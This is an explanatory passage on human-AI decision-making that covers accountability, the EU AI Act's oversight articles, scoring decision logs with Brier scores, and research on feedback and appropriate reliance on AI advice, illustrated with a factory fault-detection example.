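One named person should answer for each decision, including those an AI system makes alone. On the production line, the manager answers for the costs, the choice to stop or run, and the limits on what the AI system may do. The engineer answers for the inspection and any likelihood ratio they supplied. The manager also needs enough time and information to reject a recommendation, because someone who approves whatever appears on the screen takes the blame without controlling the decision.

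Others should judge the manager by what the team knew and could reasonably have found out. If the 73% estimate is well calibrated, about 27% of stops made at that probability will prove needless, so one needless stop doesn't show that the manager decided badly. Skipping a check that was clearly worth doing would be a better reason for criticism.

European Union law will regulate part of this. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the amended text, overseers must be able to:

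- understand what the system can and cannot do, and interpret its output correctly;
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU postponed it with an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives its start date as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The system on the production line would fall under Article 14 only if it counted as high-risk, for instance as a safety component of such a product.

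Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, will also have duties from the same dates. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Neither article specifies who is liable when a decision turns out badly.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, although workload, training and other conditions that deployers control also cause it. They warn that providers may do no more than issue a notice. Enforcement will also be difficult, because showing that someone relied too much on a system usually requires knowing the right answer.

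They also warn that the rule could lead people to overrule AI systems too often. The evidence supports this concern. The radiologists reading knee scans and the people in the ChatBench study used AI too little, and a rule that mentions only over-reliance does not help them.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to draw on current research into how people work with AI. Most of those standards are still unfinished, which is one reason for the postponement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, which covers quality management.

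## Checking outcomes and learning when to rely on each other

The plant manager follows the joint estimate of 73% and stops the line, and the maintenance team finds a worn bearing. This outcome alone can't show that 73% was a good estimate, because 57% and 91% were also on the correct side of 50%. The engineer and the AI system can learn from it only by adding it to a record of many similar cases.

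### The decision log

Someone should fill in every line of the log except the outcome before anyone knows the outcome.

| Entry | Production line |
|---|---|
| Question | Was any part outside the manual's limits at 9:00 on 3 March? |
| Engineer's first judgement | 57% |
| AI system's first judgement | 47% |
| Joint judgement | 73% |
| Decision | Plant manager stopped the line (threshold 60%) |
| Outcome | Worn bearing, found by the maintenance team |
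| AI system used | Model version, instructions and search tools |

The team should score both first judgements and the joint judgement separately, to see whether working together made its estimates better or worse.

The next table gives the Brier scores for this case and the long-run average scores if 73% of machines with the same evidence are faulty. The last row shows the estimate the team would have made if it had counted the vibration reading twice.

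| Judgement | Score if faulty | Score if sound | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, 57% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.223 |
| AI system, 47% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.264 |
| Joint, 73% | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.198 |
| Overconfident, 91% | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.233 |

The overconfident estimate scores best if the machine is faulty, and the AI system's estimate scores best if the machine is sound. The joint estimate doesn't score best in either case, but it has the best average. Nobody with only this evidence could expect to score below 0.198.

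The team would need about 180 such cases to have an 80% chance of showing that a forecast of 73% scores better than one of 91%. They could detect the overconfidence sooner by counting faults, because after about 35 cases forecast at 91%, they would usually have found too few faults for that figure to be right.

A poor average Brier score can come from bad calibration or from an inability to tell cases apart. The score equals b(1 − b) + calibration error − resolution, where b is the share of cases in which the claim is true and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate true claims from false ones. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices judged whether white blood cells in images were cancerous. Half of the cells were, so always answering 50% would score 0.25. One group began with a calibration error of 0.063 and a resolution of 0.058, which implies a score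 of roughly 0.255. They classified about 70% of the cells correctly, but they were so overconfident that they scored slightly worse than if they had always answered 50%. People like this need to correct their percentages, while people with good calibration and low resolution need better evidence.

### How teams have done so far

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), pooled 370 comparisons from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. If a team averages 75 points, its better member averages 80 and the standard deviation is 20, g is about −0.25.

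On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval of −0.39 to −0.07). Teams outperformed both when people were better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI system when it was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI system 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Neither the AI system's explanations nor its stated confidence made a significant difference.

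Most of those AI systems predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the same researchers' self-updating analysis of experiments with generative AI, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

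The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because few of the experiments tested the AI system alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and they accept only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to lag behind the newest models. Still, two sets of studies with almost no overlap had results in the same direction. Teams that divided the work between the person and the AI system did better than others, though that analysis was exploratory.

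### Feedback, explanations and cause

Participants in most of these experiments never found out when the AI system was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies from the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 gave participants the right answer during the main task. The typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice.

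| Conditions | Comparisons | g against the better party | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| All with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes whether to believe them. The negative result for explanations without feedback is fairly clear, but the positive result for explanations with feedback is much weaker, because its interval includes zero and its 24 comparisons come from only four studies.

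None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the table compares different studies with different tasks and participants. If researchers who give feedback also tend to choose tasks on which people and AI systems are evenly matched, the human-AI teams in their studies would show more synergy even if the feedback did nothing. Adding 12 other features of the studies to the analysis, one at a time, didn't change the direction of the effects. That makes some alternative explanations less likely, but it can't account for differences that nobody recorded.

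Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can blame participants for a bad decision only if an ideal reasoner could have found the best one from the same information. That reasoner would need to know how the researchers score answers, how common each outcome is, and how closely the AI system's advice tracks the truth. Of 39 studies that reported flaws in people's decisions, only 10 gave participants all this information in at least one condition.

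A participant who doesn't know whether an AI system is right 60% or 95% of the time can't judge how much to rely on it. Calling the result "overreliance" blames the participant for a gap in the instructions. But this objection doesn't make the teams' results any better, and people at work often lack the same information, which a log can supply.

### Experiments that vary feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback directly with a language model, GPT-4.5. In their third experiment, 420 students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then reconsidered five of them with the model's advice. For each student, the model argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it argued against a right answer the student was very sure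 of. The researchers randomly assigned students to learn the correct answer after each question or not, and to get either a conversation or a one-line recommendation.

| Share who gave up the right answer on the fifth question | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One line, feedback | 25% | 6% |
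| One line, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The model's record made no significant difference to students who received no feedback. Students who received feedback learned to resist a model that had misled them, but those who had seen the model succeed four times were easier to mislead on the fifth question than those who had seen no results. A track record shows how often an adviser is right, but people still need a way to check the current case.

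The experiment supports the value of feedback more strongly than a special role for explanations. Feedback also mattered when the model gave one-line recommendations, and its effect was not significantly larger in conversations. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers told the model to persuade, while a good explanation should help people find errors. Learning was also far from complete. In an earlier experiment with questions students were unsure about, a model still persuaded 61% of the students after it had been wrong four times and they had received feedback each time.

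People can learn more over a longer series of cases. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 cases each, with immediate feedback. Participants saw an AI system's answer and its stated confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. When the system was overconfident, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten cases to 87% in the last ten. When it was underconfident, accuracy rose from 62% to 88%. In a third version, high confidence meant that the system was probably wrong, and 44% of participants failed to learn this.

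The researchers describe the learning on the log-odds scale:

perceived log-odds = b + w × stated log-odds.

Here b is a person's general trust in the system and w is how much weight they give its stated confidence. After each case, the person shifts both in proportion to the gap between the outcome and what they expected. Suppose someone starts with b = 0 and w = 1, adjusts by a tenth of the error, and sees an answer given with 90% confidence turn out wrong. Then b falls to −0.09 and w to 0.80, so they treat the next 90% answer as 84% likely to be right. If the first answer had been right, that figure would have risen only to about 90.5%.

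This was a favourable setting because the confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time. Every participant also received feedback, so the study can't show how much of the learning depended on it.

People may also react too weakly to errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten diagrams made by an AI tool, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents for success. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool kept the same error rates, using it would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. The bids therefore fell as errors increased, but by less than a third as much as the tool's value. This comparison is rough, because success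 in the paid tasks also depended on the participant's own instructions to the tool. The bids did not differ significantly depending on whether the errors were in easy or hard diagrams.

Learning to judge one's own confidence seems to be harder. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites earlier findings that seeing the right answer after each case does not improve people's calibration. In its own experiment, 300 novices judged cell images with feedback, practised with predictions from an AI system that was right 94% of the time, and then worked alone. Calibration improved only in the group shown probabilities that understated how good the system was, and not in those shown accurate probabilities or plain yes-or-no answers. That group's calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Its members mostly learned to give less confident answers, so the same display might not help people who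 are already too cautious.

The engineer still needs the AI system's best-calibrated figure to make a decision, but a summary of the engineer's own record is likely to be more useful for training than the latest outcome.

### When outcomes are late, rare or changed by the decision

The participants who received feedback got it immediately, and it was always correct, but few jobs provide feedback like that. Jones and colleagues note that the results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many things besides the advice.

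When final outcomes arrive late, the team can score predictions that it can check sooner. For example, before testing the vibration sensor with the hand-held meter, it put the chance that the sensor works at 62%, a figure it can score within minutes. Someone who predicts test results well may still misjudge what those results imply about faults, so once the final outcomes arrive, the team should compare scores for predicting test results with scores for predicting faults.

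**Rare outcomes.** If only 5 machines in 1,000 are faulty, 200 ordinary cases will contain about one fault. The team can instead test both parties on records of machines that maintenance staff have already opened, half of them faulty, if neither has seen the answers. This measures how often each recognises a fault and how often it raises a false alarm. It doesn't test whether their probabilities are accurate in everyday work, where faults are much rarer. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 6 means an 86% chance of a fault in the test set but about 3% on the factory floor.

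**Outcomes that nobody sees.** If the maintenance team opened only the machines the manager stopped, the log would show needless stops but not missed faults. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states, "Human decisions often determine whether the true outcome (label) is observed."

Auditing a random sample solves much of this problem. Suppose the manager leaves 900 machines running and the maintenance team opens 90 of them, chosen at random. If 9 have faults, the manager has probably missed about 90 faulty machines in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 160. The sample has to be random because people tend to inspect machines that look suspicious, often for reasons they never write down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with decision-makers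 who act on such unrecorded information. In that case, an analyst who makes no further assumptions can work out only a range for how well an algorithm would have done in their place.

**Outcomes that the decision changes.** *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that people see only the outcome of the decision they made, not what would have happened had they chosen differently. The engineer and the AI system avoided this problem by asking what condition the machine was in instead of whether it would break down. A doctor who wants to know whether treatment is worthwhile can't always avoid it this way.

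In low-stakes work, the team can decide some close cases by tossing a coin and compare the results, but nobody should do this where someone could get hurt. On the production line, the average cost of a wrong choice is the distance from the 60% threshold times 500,000, so within two percentage points of the threshold it is at most 10,000.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers call reliance appropriate when people follow an AI system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Reliance is a behavior, so asking people how much they trust the system doesn't measure it. Counting how often they agree with the system isn't enough either, because the count doesn't separate right advice from wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two best answers to difficult questions adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and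 61% when it was wrong. Their acceptance was therefore weak evidence that the suggestion was right, with a likelihood ratio of 1.3.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the measures used in 22 studies. An invented log of 200 yes-or-no cases shows how the measures differ. The engineer's first answer and the AI system's answer were both right in 120 cases and both wrong in 10, and the engineer kept the shared answer each time. Only the AI system was right in 45 cases, and the engineer switched to its answer in 30 of them. Only the engineer was right at first in the other 25, and the engineer switched to the AI system's wrong answer in 10 of them.

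| Measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: final answers that match the AI system's | 85% | Whether those answers were right |
| Switching: first answers that the engineer changed | 20% | Whether the changes helped |
| Over-reliance: wrong advice that the engineer accepted | 57% (20 of 35) | In half of these cases, the engineer had already made the same mistake |
| Under-reliance: right advice that the engineer rejected | 9% (15 of 165) | The figure is low mainly because the two already agreed on 120 cases |
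| Relative AI reliance: switches when only the AI system was right | 67% (30 of 45) | Following every recommendation would score 100% |
| Relative self-reliance: answers kept when only the engineer was right | 60% (15 of 25) | Ignoring every recommendation would score 100% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 64% (45 of 70) | Always following the AI system would also score 64% |

The last four measures are most useful when read together, and the last three require the engineer's first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the first answer already matched the advice.

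The engineer showed some judgement. Switching to the AI system's answer in 40 of the 70 disagreements at random would have produced about 36 right answers, and the engineer got 45. But the final answers were right in 165 of the 200 cases, the same number as the AI system's own. The engineer was right in 30 of the 40 cases where they switched, but in only 15 of the 30 where they kept their own answer. For the two together to do better than the AI system alone, the engineer has to overrule it more selectively.

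A change in how often people follow advice can look like better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed right advice 68% of the time with one interface and 77% with another, but they also followed wrong advice more often with the second, 65% of the time instead of 56%. With both interfaces, they were about 1.2 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice, so the second made them follow more advice without making them better at telling right from wrong. Support can also improve people's judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who read a language model's explanations on law school admission questions accepted 89% of right answers and corrected 48% of wrong ones. Both rates were the highest among the kinds of support tested.

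None of these measures accounts for how much harm an error does or whether the person could have avoided it with the information available. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It separates the loss from following the AI system too often or too rarely from the loss due to not telling good advice from bad. People who follow the system too often or too rarely need to know how accurate it is, while those who can't tell good advice from bad need better evidence on each case.

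The AI system also has to learn how far to rely on the engineer, which it will do only if someone adds the results to its instructions, memory or training data. Suppose that, according to the log, the engineer found metal flakes in 24 of 40 faulty machines and 30 of 100 sound ones. The likelihood ratio is then 60% divided by 30%, or 2, and both should use it next time instead of their earlier estimate of 3.
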